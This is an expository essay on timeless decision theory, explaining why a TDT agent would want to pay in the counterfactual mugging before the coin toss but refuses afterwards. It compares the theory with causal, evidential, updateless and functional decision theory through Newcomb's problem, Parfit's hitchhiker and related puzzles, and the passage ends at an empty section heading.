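# Timeless decision theory and its dynamic inconsistency in the counterfactual mugging

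## The puzzle, and the decision theory needed to follow it

Decision theory is the study of how an agent with given aims and beliefs ought to choose. *Timeless Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky 2010) presented timeless decision theory (TDT) as an extension of causal decision theory, the dominant view among specialists at the time. An agent who follows TDT chooses as if she were settling what her decision procedure outputs wherever someone runs or predicts it. Yudkowsky designed the theory for puzzles in which somebody has predicted the agent's choice before she makes it, but it has trouble with one such puzzle, the counterfactual mugging. Before a coin toss, a TDT agent wants to be someone who will pay $100 if she loses, but once she has lost, she refuses to pay.

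### The counterfactual mugging

Vladimir Nesov introduced the case in *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009), a post on the discussion forum LessWrong. Omega, an honest and reliable predictor, tells you that it has just tossed a fair coin. The coin came up tails, so Omega asks you for $100. Had the coin come up heads, Omega would have paid you $10,000, but only if it predicted that you would hand over the $100 on tails. Omega can predict what you would do in a situation that never arises, without asking you.

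Nesov rules out the obvious ways around the problem. If you pay, "nothing else will happen differently in reality as a result", and you will never meet Omega again. You heard of the game only after the toss, so you couldn't have committed yourself beforehand, for instance by signing a contract to forfeit $1,000 to a third party if you refuse. A postscript adds that the coin lands the same way in nearly all parallel worlds, so you can't take comfort in the thought that it landed the other way in many of them.

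Most people feel some pull towards keeping the $100. One commenter under the post argued that Omega has already flipped the coin and there is no repetition, so paying cannot raise anybody's chance of getting $10,000. The opposite reaction comes from considering the moment before the toss, when a willingness to pay was worth an average of $4,950 on Nesov's figures. Another commenter asked readers to imagine that the coin came up heads and Omega apologised, saying it would have paid them if it had not foreseen a refusal. They would then wish they had been the sort of person who pays, and the commenter concluded that anyone who wants to be that sort of person had better pay when asked.

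A third commenter proposed an everyday version of the case. While you are out, a friend spends $100 of his own money to buy you one of the last two tickets in a $10,000 draw. The ticket loses, and he would like his $100 back. Many people would repay him, but the replies show why this does not settle much. Keeping the friendship is a separate reason to repay him. More importantly, nothing in the story makes the prize depend on whether you would have repaid him after a loss, whereas in the mugging, what Omega pays on heads depends on what you would do on tails.

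Intuitions also shift with the telling. LessWrong's reference entry on the puzzle reports Yudkowsky's view that most people would pay if Omega were a regular part of the environment and asked such things all the time. The same entry describes general agreement that anyone able to commit herself before the toss should do so, which leaves the dispute to the person who made no such commitment. (The idea may be older than the post. A commenter traces an independent version, by a writer named Korff, to a report of 2007 by the philosopher Kenny Easwaran.)

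### Expected utility, policies and updating

The theories in this dispute all use expected utility. A utility is a number that measures how much an agent values an outcome, and the expected utility of an option is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. In Yudkowsky's example, vanilla ice cream has utility 5 for you, chocolate 10, and no ice cream 0. A 90 per cent chance of vanilla then has an expected utility of 4.5 and a 50 per cent chance of chocolate has 5, so you should swap the chance of vanilla for the chance of chocolate. In the money puzzles below, a dollar counts as one unit of utility.

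The probabilities have to be the right ones for the act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* gives the example of a student who reasons that studying is wasted effort whether he is going to pass his exam or fail it, so he may as well not study. He has misused the principle of dominance, under which one should prefer an act to another if it gives a better result in every possible state of the world. The principle is safe only when the act makes no difference to which state obtains, and studying makes a difference to whether he passes. The two older theories disagree about what "makes a difference" should mean.

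So far an option has been a single act. An option can also be a policy, a rule that assigns an act to each observation the agent might make. *Embedded Agency* (2019) illustrates the difference with a card game. Alice draws a card that is equally likely to be High or Low, and she may show it or hide it. An opponent who predicts her habits perfectly, but cannot see a hidden card, then states his probability that the card is High. Suppose Alice loses the square of that probability in dollars.

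If she draws Low, showing the card is the best single act, because the opponent's probability drops to zero and she loses nothing. But if her policy is to show Low cards, a hidden card can only be High, so she loses the full dollar whenever she draws High, an average of 50 cents a game. If she hides every card, the opponent's best estimate stays at one half, and she loses 25 cents each game. The better policy therefore requires her to hide a Low card, even though that looks like a mistake once she holds one. *Embedded Agency* treats the game as equivalent to the counterfactual mugging, where the agent has a choice only when the coin lands tails and it is asked for money, so it has just two policies to compare, paying and refusing.

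Updating is what separates the two ways of looking at Alice's card. To update is to replace one's prior probabilities with probabilities conditional on what one has observed. The rule for a hypothesis H and an observation E is

p(H | E) = p(H and E) / p(E).

Before the toss, heads has probability one half. After Omega, who never lies, reports tails, heads has probability zero, so what would have happened on heads carries no weight in any average the agent then computes. This is nearly always how we want learning to work, and much of the argument over the mugging is about whether we want it to work that way there.

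### Newcomb's problem and the chewing gum

The physicist William Newcomb devised the best-known puzzle about predicted choice, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. Omega sets out two boxes. Box A is transparent and holds $1,000. Box B is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. You may take box B alone or both boxes. Omega has already predicted your choice and put the million in box B only if it predicted that you would take box B alone.

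| | Omega predicted one box | Omega predicted two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Take box B only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Read down either column and taking both boxes is better by $1,000. Read across the people who have played, and those who took one box are millionaires. Evidential decision theory (EDT) sides with the millionaires. It ranks acts by expected utility conditional on performing them:

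EDT: expected utility of a = Σ u(o) · p(o | a)

Here a is an act, o runs over the possible outcomes, and u(o) is the utility of an outcome. If Omega predicts perfectly, taking one box scores 1,000,000 and taking both scores 1,000. At 90 per cent accuracy the scores are 900,000 and 101,000, and taking one box scores higher whenever Omega's accuracy is above 50.05 per cent.

Causal decision theory (CDT) ranks acts by their causal effects. The Alignment Forum's *Causal decision theories* describes the procedure as a piece of imagination: take the universe as it stands when you act, change only your physical act, and run the laws of physics forward from there. In the formula an intervention replaces the conditioning:

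CDT: expected utility of a = Σ u(o) · p(o | do(a))

The expression do(a) means that the act is set to a directly, regardless of what would otherwise have caused it. Your choice now can't change what is in box B, so your probability q that it holds the million is the same whichever act you choose. Taking one box scores 1,000,000q and taking both scores 1,000,000q + 1,000, so the causal agent takes both whatever q is. Defenders of CDT know that their agents end up with less money than one-boxers. As Yudkowsky recounts, the philosophers Allan Gibbard and William Harper replied in 1978 that if a good predictor richly rewards irrationality, then irrational people will be rich.

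Were Newcomb's problem the only test, EDT might look like the obvious choice for anyone who wants the million. The chewing-gum problem is the standard kind of case on the other side. (Yudkowsky's version replaces an older one about smoking, because everyone knows that smoking does in fact cause cancer.) Researchers find that people who chew gum die of throat abscesses far more often than people who do not. A second study then turns up a gene, CGTA, that makes people prone to abscesses and also inclines them to chew. With the gene taken into account, the mortality rates are these:

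| | Chew gum | Don't chew gum |
|---|---|---|
| Gene present | 89% die | 99% die |
| Gene absent | 8% die | 11% die |

Gum kills the bacteria that cause the abscesses, so chewers do better in both rows. Yet a decision to chew is bad news, because it suggests that you carry the gene. A CDT agent chews, while an EDT agent, at least on the straightforward reading of EDT, abstains and gives up a real medical benefit to avoid a bad sign. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this as a contrast between efficacy and auspiciousness, and most people who encounter the gum case favor efficacy.

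### Causal graphs and surgery

The word "intervention" still needs a precise sense, and the one Yudkowsky uses comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. A causal graph has a node for each variable and an arrow wherever one variable directly influences another. The gum problem needs three nodes. Arrows run from the gene to chewing, from the gene to death, and from chewing to death. Each node carries the probabilities of its values given the nodes that point into it, and the probability of any full combination is the product:

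p(gene, chew, death) = p(gene) · p(chew | gene) · p(death | gene, chew)

Yudkowsky gives no frequencies for the gene, so for illustration we will assume that half the population carries it, and that 90 per cent of carriers and 10 per cent of non-carriers chew. We can then compare seeing someone chew with making someone chew.

If you merely observe that a person chews gum, your probability that she has the gene rises from 50 to 90 per cent. Her risk of death is then 0.9 × 89 + 0.1 × 8, or about 81 per cent. If she abstains, the probability of the gene falls to 10 per cent and her risk of death is about 20 per cent. The EDT formula uses these figures, which make chewing gum appear to raise the risk of death.

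To compute the effect of an intervention, one performs surgery on the graph by deleting the arrow from the gene to chewing, setting chewing to the chosen value, and recomputing everything downstream. The gene is upstream, so its probability stays at 50 per cent. The risk is now 0.5 × 89 + 0.5 × 8, or 48.5 per cent, for someone made to chew, and 55 per cent for someone made to abstain. The CDT formula uses these numbers, so it correctly shows that gum is mildly protective.

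*A Comparison of Decision Algorithms on Newcomblike Problems* (Altair, 2013) works through a similar medical case, in which a parasite makes people fond of cats. It shows that the evidential agent resists her fondness only if the correlation between the behaviour and the disease is strong enough relative to the stakes, which an example with a single set of numbers can hide. The causal agent's choice does not depend on that correlation.

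Causal graphs also show when one fact stops being evidence about another. Suppose gum had no medical effect, so the graph had no arrow from chewing to death. Chewing and death would still be correlated in the population because of the gene. But once you knew whether a person had the gene, learning that she chewed would not change your estimate of her risk. Statisticians say that the gene screens off death from chewing.

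Some evidential theorists have used screening off to rescue their theory, an approach known as the tickle defence. An agent inclined to chew can notice her own craving. If the gene works through the craving, then noticing it already gives her the evidence that she may carry the gene. Chewing adds no further evidence, so she may as well have the protection. This is a fair reply, but it requires an agent who can see her own motives clearly. The philosopher Ellery Eells extended it to agents who cannot, by letting them treat a tentative decision as evidence and then reconsider. According to Yudkowsky, Eells also concluded that an evidential agent who reasons this way takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem, which removes the main attraction of EDT for anyone who wanted the million. Below, EDT means the version without the tickle defence, which takes a single box and abstains from gum.

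In the causal graph of Newcomb's problem, the agent's state of mind early in the morning influences both her later choice and Omega's prediction, which determines the contents of box B. Conditioning on her choice can therefore change the probabilities of what the box contains, because the choice is evidence about her earlier state of mind. Surgery cuts the arrow into the choice, so it leaves those probabilities unchanged.

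Drawn this way, the two problems look alike because each has a common cause behind the act and the thing the agent cares about. Gibbard and Harper thought they had the same structure. Yudkowsky disagreed, and pointed to a difference that even a causal agent should accept. If she could make an unbreakable resolution before Omega predicts her choice, she would resolve to take only box B, because the resolution would cause Omega to fill it. She has no reason to resolve in advance not to chew gum. A TDT agent takes only box B and chews gum, a combination that neither CDT nor plain EDT recommends.

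In the counterfactual mugging, the two older theories agree that the agent should refuse to pay. Both formulas use her probabilities at the moment of choice, when she already knows that the coin fell tails. Neither conditioning on the act of paying nor intervening on it makes heads possible again. LessWrong's entry likewise describes both kinds of agent as refusing.

### Dynamic inconsistency

Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens and survive. He knows their song will make him want to steer towards them, so he has his crew tie him to the mast and tells them to ignore his later orders. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) uses the story to illustrate precommitment, a step taken in advance that fixes a later act, often with some downside. Without the ropes, Ulysses's later choice would conflict with his plan. Decision theorists call this kind of mismatch dynamic inconsistency.

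Dynamic inconsistency differs from an ordinary change of plan. Someone who plans to walk to work but takes the bus because she sees a storm coming has learned something that her plan did not allow for. The Institut Louis Bachelier's *perception risk and long term decision making* calls a plan inconsistent when the agent will reconsider it even though everything she expected has come true. Ulysses, for example, expected the song and expected to be moved by it. The LessWrong Wiki's *Dynamic inconsistency* gives a more exact test: you think, "If things turn out like X, I should do Y", things turn out like X, and you do not do Y. A person who decides on Tuesday that she should not drink whisky before the weekend, however tempted she is, and then drinks it on Wednesday meets the test. A person who does not feel like swimming on Tuesday but swims on Wednesday does not meet it, because on Tuesday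 she had no view about Wednesday.

On this test, new information excuses a reversal only if the plan didn't already cover it. In the counterfactual mugging, the agent learns that the coin fell tails, but she knew beforehand that this was one of two possible outcomes, and the plan to pay was made for that case.

In the sense that matters for TDT, an agent is dynamically inconsistent if it prefers one plan in advance and a different act when the time comes, even though its basic preferences over outcomes have not changed. The agent in the mugging values money exactly as much after the toss as before it. Ulysses differs in this respect, because the song changes what he wants.

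Yudkowsky has an example closer to this, adapted from the economist Maurice Allais. At noon someone rolls a hundred-sided die. If it shows more than 34, the game ends and you get nothing. Otherwise, at five past, a switch decides your prize. On setting Y you receive $2,400 for certain, and on setting X you have 33 chances in 34 of $2,500. Before noon, X amounts to a 33 per cent chance of $2,500 and Y to a 34 per cent chance of $2,400, and many people prefer X. Once the die has come up 34 or less, many of the same people prefer the certain $2,400. If the switch starts at Y, someone with both preferences will pay a penny before noon to move it to X and another penny after noon to move it back, losing two cents to leave the switch where it started.

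An agent who maximises expected utility does not fall into this trap. The die roll multiplies the values of both settings by the same 34 per cent, so whichever setting is better before noon is also better after it. The branch on which the game ends has the same value whatever she would have done with the switch, so dropping it when the die comes up low does not change which setting is better. This holds only if what happens on one branch does not depend on what the agent would do on another. Omega's offer breaks that condition, since the $10,000 on heads goes only to someone who would pay on tails.

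## Why the theory wants to pay before the toss and refuses after it

Some short calculations show at which step a TDT agent's ranking of paying and refusing flips.

### Before the toss

Suppose she hears about the game before Omega tosses the coin. She can compare being a payer, someone who hands over $100 on tails, with being a refuser. If Omega predicts perfectly, the values are:

payer: ½ × (−100) + ½ × 10,000 = 4,950

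refuser: ½ × 0 + ½ × 0 = 0

A causal agent would arrive at the same figures as a TDT agent if she could fix her later answer before Omega predicted it, because fixing the answer would cause the prediction. Either agent would give up any sum below $4,950 for a reliable way to ensure that she pays if Omega asks.

Omega can also be a good deal less than perfect. Let p be the probability that it correctly predicts what she would do on tails. A payer then collects the prize on heads with probability p, and a refuser collects it through Omega's mistake with probability 1 − p:

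payer: ½ × (−100) + ½ × p × 10,000 = 5,000p − 50

refuser: ½ × (1 − p) × 10,000 = 5,000 − 5,000p

The payer has the higher expected winnings whenever Omega's accuracy, p, exceeds 50.5 per cent. At 90 per cent accuracy, the payer expects $4,450 and the refuser $500, and at 51 per cent the payer is still $50 ahead. In general, the threshold is one half plus the price divided by twice the prize. The same formula applies to Newcomb's problem, where $1,000 and $1,000,000 give a threshold of 50.05 per cent, above which an evidential agent takes one box. Before the toss, being a payer therefore requires only slightly more trust in Omega than one-boxing does.

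### After tails

The rule that a TDT agent follows explains why its preference changes when the coin lands. *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky 2009) introduces this rule with two calculators, one on Mars and one on Venus, both set to multiply 123 by 456. You might know the complete initial physical state of each machine and still not know the answer. If you then learn that the calculator on Mars shows 56,088, you will conclude that the one on Venus does too. An ordinary causal graph does not allow this inference, because knowing both machines' full initial states should screen off one display from the other. Yudkowsky's remedy is to add a logical node, which represents the unknown output of a fixed computation. Here the node represents the result of the multiplication and has arrows to both displays.

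An agent's decision is also the output of a computation, and a good predictor has some way of working out the same output. A TDT agent therefore gives her own decision a logical node, which we can call D. She conditions the graph on everything she knows, K, and then performs surgery on D, where a causal agent would perform it on the physical act:

TDT: expected utility of a = Σ u(o) · p(setting D to a would lead to o | K)

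In Newcomb's problem, arrows run from D to her act and to Omega's prediction. Setting D to "one box" changes both, so she expects to find the million and takes one box. In the gum problem, an arrow runs from D to chewing, but none runs from D to the gene. Setting D to "chew" therefore leaves her probability of having the gene unchanged and lowers her risk of death, so she chews.

The graph for the counterfactual mugging has five nodes: the coin, D, her answer, Omega's prediction, and the money she ends up with. D is here the output of her computation when Omega reports tails and asks for $100. The coin has no incoming arrows. Arrows run from D to her answer and to the prediction, and from the coin, the answer and the prediction to the money. If the coin lands tails, the money depends only on her answer. If it lands heads, the money depends only on the prediction, because Omega doesn't ask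 her for anything.

If heads and tails were still equally likely, surgery on D would give her the same figures as before the toss, $4,950 for "pay" and $0 for "refuse". But she has heard Omega report tails, and K includes that report, so heads now has probability zero. The same surgery on the same graph now gives −$100 for "pay" and $0 for "refuse", so she keeps her money.

The arrow from D to the prediction remains in this second calculation, and she still believes that if her computation had returned "pay", Omega would have predicted payment. This belief no longer affects her choice, because on tails the prediction doesn't change how much money she has.

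A small change to the story brings this out. Let q be the probability she still gives to heads when she settles her answer. Paying is then worth

(1 − q) × (−100) + q × 10,000 = 10,100q − 100

which is positive whenever q is above 1 in 101. Suppose she hears the result from a messenger who gets it wrong twice in a hundred times, and has to settle at that moment what she will say if Omega asks for money. Heads keeps a probability of 2 per cent, paying is worth $102, and a TDT agent pays. She refuses only when heads has all but vanished from her probabilities.

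An agent may perform surgery on her physical act or on D and, independently, may use her probabilities from before the toss or update them on tails. In the table, r is the probability that Omega has predicted payment. Surgery on the physical act doesn't change r.

| | Probabilities from before the toss | Probabilities updated on tails |
|---|---|---|
| Surgery on the physical act | pay 5,000r − 50, refuse 5,000r | pay −100, refuse 0 |
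| Surgery on the logical node | pay 4,950, refuse 0 | pay −100, refuse 0 |

Paying is the better choice in only one of the four cells. A causal agent who did not update would still refuse, by a margin of $50, so any case for paying requires the logical node. The TDT agent already has that node, but she refuses because she updates. Updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, removes the update.

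Before the toss, the agent would like to be someone who pays on tails, but reaching that conclusion isn't enough to make her one. She will run her decision procedure again after learning that the coin landed tails, and she can foresee that she will then refuse. Omega can foresee this too, so she gets nothing on heads unless she first finds a way to bind or change herself.

### Why the best act usually belongs to the best plan

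An agent who maximises expected utility could safely update in the game with the hundred-sided die, and the reason is general. Let a policy π assign the act π(x) to each observation x. In an ordinary decision tree the value of the policy is a sum with one term for each observation:

V(π) = Σ p(x) · v(x, π(x))

Here v(x, a) is the expected utility of doing a after observing x. Each term depends on the act for only one observation, so the sum is largest when each term is maximised separately. Someone who waits to observe x, updates and then picks the best act maximises v(x, a). A planner would have chosen the same act for that observation, since p(x) does not depend on the act.

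For example, suppose a dealer tosses a fair coin. On tails he offers you a $150 voucher for $100, and on heads a $30 voucher for $50. Of your four possible policies, buying only on tails is worth $25 on average, buying either way $15, never buying $0, and buying only on heads −$10. The best policy, buying only on tails, is also what you would choose if you waited to see the coin before deciding.

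In the mugging there is a single act to choose, the answer a that she gives on tails, and it appears in both terms:

V(a) = ½ · v(tails, a) + ½ · v(heads, a)

Paying contributes −$50 through the tails term and $5,000 through the heads term. After the coin lands tails, a TDT agent maximises only v(tails, a). She drops the heads term because she knows the coin didn't land heads, although her choice affects that term far more than the tails term.

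A commenter on Abram Demski's *Two Types of Updatelessness* connects this with the statistician Leonard Savage's theorem that an agent whose preferences meet certain conditions chooses as if she were maximising expected utility. In Savage's framework, an act assigns an outcome to each state of the world, and the agent does not control the states. The value of an act in one state cannot depend on what would have happened in another.

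The commenter's example was a driver who can't tell which of two intersections he has reached, but the same argument applies to the mugging. Being a payer is an act in Savage's sense, because it yields −$100 on tails and $10,000 on heads. Handing over $100 on tails is not, if we value it by its effect on what Omega does on heads. The commenter concluded that Savage's theorem leads naturally to choosing policies, which seems right for the agent before the toss. It is less clear that the theorem settles anything afterwards, because Savage's conditions apply to preferences held at one time, and an agent who has seen tails faces a new problem with only one possible state.

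### Yudkowsky's admission

Yudkowsky knew about the difficulty from the start. LessWrong's current entry on the puzzle, *Counterfactual Mugging*, notes that he included it in a 2009 post on problems he could not solve. His version used larger sums than Nesov's and swapped the sides of the coin. With Yudkowsky's sums and Nesov's coin sides, Omega asks for $1,000 on tails, and on heads it pays $1,000,000 to someone it predicts would have paid on tails. Before the toss, being someone who pays has an expected value of $499,500.

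Yudkowsky had no doubt that he wanted the agent to pay. He regarded paying as the only reflectively consistent answer, because an agent who expected to meet many such offers would rewrite herself into one who pays. An agent is reflectively consistent if, by her own standards, she does not wish to have a different decision procedure. But he conceded that he had no general theory that produced this answer. By the time Omega asks, the agent knows she will not get the million. Yudkowsky wanted her to decide as if she did not know how the coin had landed, and to act on that decision even though she knew. He could explain informally why she should, but he had no algorithm for it.

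He also said that TDT could handle problems in which other agents' behaviour was a function of the agent's own choice in the case at hand. In Newcomb's problem, whether Omega fills box B is such a function. In the mugging, once the coin has fallen tails, Omega does nothing further that depends on the agent's choice. If the coin falls heads, Omega's payment depends on what she would have chosen on tails.

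*Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* followed about a month later. In it, Yudkowsky acknowledged that Nesov and Dai might have solved one of his open problems with their updateless theory. In the discussion below the post, a reply defending TDT argues that such a theory should give "the same answer at different times", a claim that the mugging contradicts. If the claim held, any reason an agent had to rewrite herself into a different kind of agent would already be a reason to act differently, and rewriting would add nothing. Another participant did not want to become a TDT agent, because such agents would have reason to modify themselves into something closer to an updateless agent. He pointed out that TDT's supporters had used the same argument against CDT.

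### Does TDT give an answer at all?

Not all sources say that a TDT agent refuses to pay. LessWrong's older wiki entry, *Counterfactual Mugging*, and the current entry both say that TDT's answer "seems undefined". They add that Yudkowsky argued for paying if Omega repeats the offer, since paying improves the agent's chances of getting the $10,000 in later rounds.

That argument is sound on TDT's own terms. Suppose she expects n further rounds, with coins that Omega has yet to toss. If the same computation will answer in those rounds, deciding to pay now means paying in all of them, and the expected value of paying is −100 + 4,950n. A chance of slightly over 2 per cent of a single further round makes this positive. She has not updated on the later coins, so she reasons about them as she would before any toss. But Nesov ruled out further rounds in *Counterfactual Mugging* by making the deal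 unique, so the argument does not apply to the case he posed.

A reader who had seen an old article in which TDT does not pay asked on a forum, *Does TDT pay in Counterfactual Mugging?* He was puzzled that he had never seen anyone use this as a decisive argument for UDT. One respondent said that TDT is underspecified, and that Nesov claimed one could set it up by hand to pay, though others were sceptical. The respondent also thought most people did count the mugging as a good argument for UDT over TDT. Another participant tried to settle the question by comparing the payoffs for the agent's past and present selves. If TDT pays, the past self has an expected $4,950 and the present self −$100, and if it does not pay, both have $0. He found it counterintuitive that the passage of time should stop a timeless agent from winning.

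That comparison describes the conflict correctly, but it doesn't settle which self's figure the agent should use. Neither does the short statement of TDT, that one chooses as though controlling the output of one's own computation, because it doesn't mention probabilities. The formula is more definite because it conditions on what the agent knows, and in the mugging she knows that the coin fell tails.

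The charge that TDT is underspecified still has some merit. TDT takes the causal graph as given, and Yudkowsky acknowledged gaps in his account of how to construct one that includes the outputs of computations. People who want a TDT agent to pay have used these gaps to redraw the graph. With the plain graph described above, an agent following the formula refuses.

### Parfit's hitchhiker

If updating on tails stops a TDT agent from paying Omega, one would expect it to stop her from paying in other cases where she already knows the outcome. The standard test comes from the philosopher Derek Parfit. An agent is dying in the desert when a driver offers to take her to the city if she will withdraw $1,000 from a cash machine and hand it over when they arrive. The driver can't enforce the promise but detects lies with 99 per cent accuracy. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017)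 puts the cost of staying in the desert at $1,000,000. The paper presents functional decision theory (FDT), a successor to TDT that treats the decision as the output of a mathematical function.

In the desert, it is better to be someone who would pay. Her expected loss is $10,990, mostly from the 1 per cent chance that the driver wrongly takes her for a liar, compared with $990,000 for someone who would not pay. Yet both causal and evidential agents would refuse on reaching the city, since by then they are safe and paying gains them nothing. They know this, so they can't honestly promise to pay, and the driver nearly always leaves them behind.

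Suppose a TDT agent has reached the city and, for simplicity, that the driver is infallible. (A fallible driver complicates the calculation, because the rescue is also evidence about whether the driver made a mistake.) Arrows run from D to the driver's judgement, from the judgement to the rescue, and from the rescue to what the agent now sees. When she sets D to "refuse", she recomputes everything downstream, so the driver detects a lie and drives off. Refusing scores −$1,000,000 and paying scores −$1,000, so she pays, as she had hoped she would in the desert. A comment under *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* describes the same reasoning, in which the agent, after reaching safety, still calculates that the driver would not have picked her up if her computation had returned a refusal.

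The theory has someone standing in a city street evaluate an option by imagining herself in the desert, because surgery always recomputes whatever lies downstream of her decision, and that includes her present surroundings. In the mugging, no arrow leads from D to the coin, so the coin stays tails whatever value she gives to D.

The two cases also differ in who can face the choice. If the driver is infallible, nobody who would refuse to pay ever reaches the city, so no one can get there and keep the $1,000. In the mugging, people who would refuse do hear Omega report tails, and each of them ends up $100 richer than if they had paid.

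### Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes

Gary Drescher's variant of Newcomb's problem is a closer comparison because it involves only boxes and money. Yudkowsky and Soares use a version in which the agent looks into both boxes and sees that they are full. The predictor has put $1,000,000 in box B only if it predicted that she would leave the $1,000 in box A on seeing both boxes full.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that this problem has the same structure as the hitchhiker problem. The driver and the predictor each provide a benefit worth $1,000,000 only to someone they expect to give up $1,000 after receiving it. Many people still feel that one should pay the driver but take both boxes. Yudkowsky and Soares suspect that the framing causes the difference, because a death in the desert is vivid and cheating a rescuer seems shabby.

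Causal and evidential agents condition on seeing the full box, so they compare $1,001,000 for taking both boxes with $1,000,000 for taking one. They take both, so the predictor almost never gives them a full box. The FDT agent uses the full box only to identify which output of her function is in question, the one for the input "full", and intervenes on the node for that output without conditioning on what she sees. If the predictor is right 99 per cent of the time and she would take the $1,000 on finding box B empty, "one box" has an expected value of $990,010 and "both boxes" $11,000, so she takes only the full box.

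This raises a doubt about the TDT agent, who does condition on what she sees. I have so far let surgery override an observation, so that setting D to "both boxes" empties a box she can see is full. One could instead hold the observation fixed, as Yudkowsky and Soares do for CDT. The box then stays full whatever value she gives D, so taking both boxes earns her $1,000 more, and by the same reasoning she refuses to pay the driver. On this reading, TDT fails in all three problems, and its failure in the mugging is one instance of a general weakness.

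| | Surgery can override an observation | The observation stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Hitchhiker, in the city | pays | refuses |
| Transparent boxes, both full | leaves the $1,000 | takes both boxes |
| Mugging, after tails | refuses | refuses |

Yudkowsky's statements favour the reading in which surgery overrides observations. His formula conditions first and then performs surgery on D, and in *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* he lists Parfit's hitchhiker among the problems that TDT solves. When the predictor is perfect, the rival reading also requires the probability of an outcome given that she takes both boxes and box B is full, which can't happen. The choice of reading greatly affects how broad TDT's difficulty is, but a TDT agent refuses to pay in the mugging on either one.

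Whether taking both transparent boxes is a failure is disputed. *On Functional Decision Theory*, a critical discussion of the paper, defends taking both as the rational choice because it guarantees an extra $1,000. It accepts that almost everyone who takes one box ends up with $1 million, while most people who take both leave with $1,000, but denies that this makes one-boxing rational.

### Who gets the money

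The position of the coin in the graph also affects who benefits from an agent's willingness to pay. In *Two Types of Updatelessness*, Demski distinguishes "all-upside" problems, in which an agent gains by setting aside what she has learned, from "mixed-upside" problems, in which only some other possible version of her gains. The mugging is mixed-upside because the $10,000 goes to a self who saw heads, and the agent who has to decide no longer believes that self exists. LessWrong's entry contrasts the mugging in this respect with Newcomb's problem and Parfit's hitchhiker.

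Demski's example of an all-upside case is Agent Simulates Predictor, a variant of Newcomb's problem in which the agent has enough computing power to work out the prediction before she chooses. If she treats the prediction as settled and takes both boxes, a predictor who knows this will leave box B empty. She would do better to ignore what she can work out, and she would get the money herself.

One respondent questioned whether the difference lies in who gains, since in both kinds of case the benefit goes to a different possible self. The respondent argued instead that the agent asked for money in the mugging exists whatever she does, whereas in Agent Simulates Predictor a different choice can eliminate the situation the agent is in. Demski accepted the point and restated his distinction in terms of commitments. An all-upside commitment rules out some possible worlds in a way that is certainly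 an improvement, while a mixed-upside commitment is a gamble. This version fits the graphs, because the hitchhiker's choice determines whether she is in the city at all, while the agent in the mugging has no influence over the coin.

Demski also observed that the benefit of paying in a mixed-upside case depends on one's prior. Being a payer is worth $4,950 with a fair coin, but if the prior probability of heads were only 0.5 per cent, it would be worth −$49.50, and nobody would want to be a payer even before the toss.

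The prior also has to cover other agents you might meet. A commenter on Nesov's post imagined No-mega, who gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused Omega. If you meet No-mega with probability m and Omega otherwise, a policy of paying is worth an average of $4,950(1 − m) and a policy of refusing $10,000m, so refusing is better once m passes about one third. Others replied that No-mega is irrelevant once Omega has appeared. But that reply relies on updating on Omega's appearance, and an agent who does that has to explain why she should not also update on the result of the coin toss.

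Demski thought it quite possible to build a decision theory that handles the all-upside cases but fails the mixed-upside ones, and he thought a natural theory was unlikely to do the reverse. He suggested that an agent might want two mechanisms, one with strong guarantees for the all-upside cases and another with weaker guarantees for the rest. One reader saw no point in studying theories that handle only the all-upside cases, because an agent would not keep such a theory for long. If someone offered her the chance today to become an agent who will pay Omega tomorrow, she would accept on ordinary expected-utility grounds.

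## The case for refusing, and for binding oneself beforehand

Someone who would accept that offer today can still think that a person who never received it should keep her $100. According to *On Functional Decision Theory*, it is standard lore among decision theorists that an agent is sometimes better off being irrational. On that view, being disposed to pay was worthwhile before the toss, but paying after tails is still a mistake.

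### What the agent knows when Omega asks

After tails, paying costs the agent $100 and improves nothing else she cares about, now or later. Advocates of paying usually reply that payers do better on average, by $4,950. But that average gives half its weight to heads, which she knows did not happen. It gives her a reason to pay now only if she already has some reason to care how she would have fared on heads, and the average can't provide that reason. Advocates answer, correctly, that the refuser also assumes something, namely that only the tails branch counts. The $4,950 average therefore does little to settle the disagreement.

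The case for refusing is more intuitive when the stakes are higher. Suppose Omega asks for your hand instead of $100, and would have saved your life if the coin had landed heads. Before the toss, this was a good bargain. But once the coin has landed tails, your life is in no danger, and you would be giving up your hand for nothing.

The refuser can also appeal to two general arguments for updating, both described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory*. Brian Skyrms showed that if an agent looks ahead sensibly but plans to revise her beliefs by some rule other than updating, certain contrived sequences of choices will leave her with a sure loss. Peter Hammond argued that only an agent who updates and maximises expected utility can carry out whichever plan looked best at the start, whatever the decision tree. These are good reasons to update in general. But in Omega's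 game, one branch pays according to what the agent would do on the other, which doesn't happen in an ordinary decision tree. A TDT agent can therefore update and maximise expected utility and still be unable to carry out her best plan.

The refuser assumes that whatever an agent knows must stay true in every alternative she considers. In the mugging, this means the coin fell tails in both alternatives, so refusing is better by $100. But a defender of TDT cannot accept the principle in so broad a form, because it also implies that Parfit's hitchhiker, who knows she has reached the city, should keep the driver's $1,000.

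TDT's defenders therefore need an exception for known facts that depend on the decision, which would cover the rescue but not the coin toss. They can give a reason for it. An agent could refuse to pay an infallible driver in the city only if the same computation gave two different answers, but it can refuse to pay Omega after tails without contradiction.

Causal theorists reject the exception and hold everything fixed. *On Functional Decision Theory* argues for this with a case of blackmail. You have done something that would ruin you if it came out, and a single $1 payment to a blackmailer would keep it secret. Under FDT, you should not pay, because blackmailers tend to leave alone people they expect to refuse. The essay's objection is that you *are* being blackmailed, so you can no longer choose to avoid blackmail. In the comments, its author adds that how a situation came about is generally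 irrelevant to which choice is right. He would compare theories by their results across a wide range of decision problems, no matter how those problems arose.

Refusing Omega wins easily on that test, since among people who have heard tails, the refusers are $100 richer. But a TDT agent can't adopt the test in every case, because it would also favor cheating the driver. The essay concedes that neither side can establish its verdict on blackmail from neutral premises.

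### Having the disposition and acting on it

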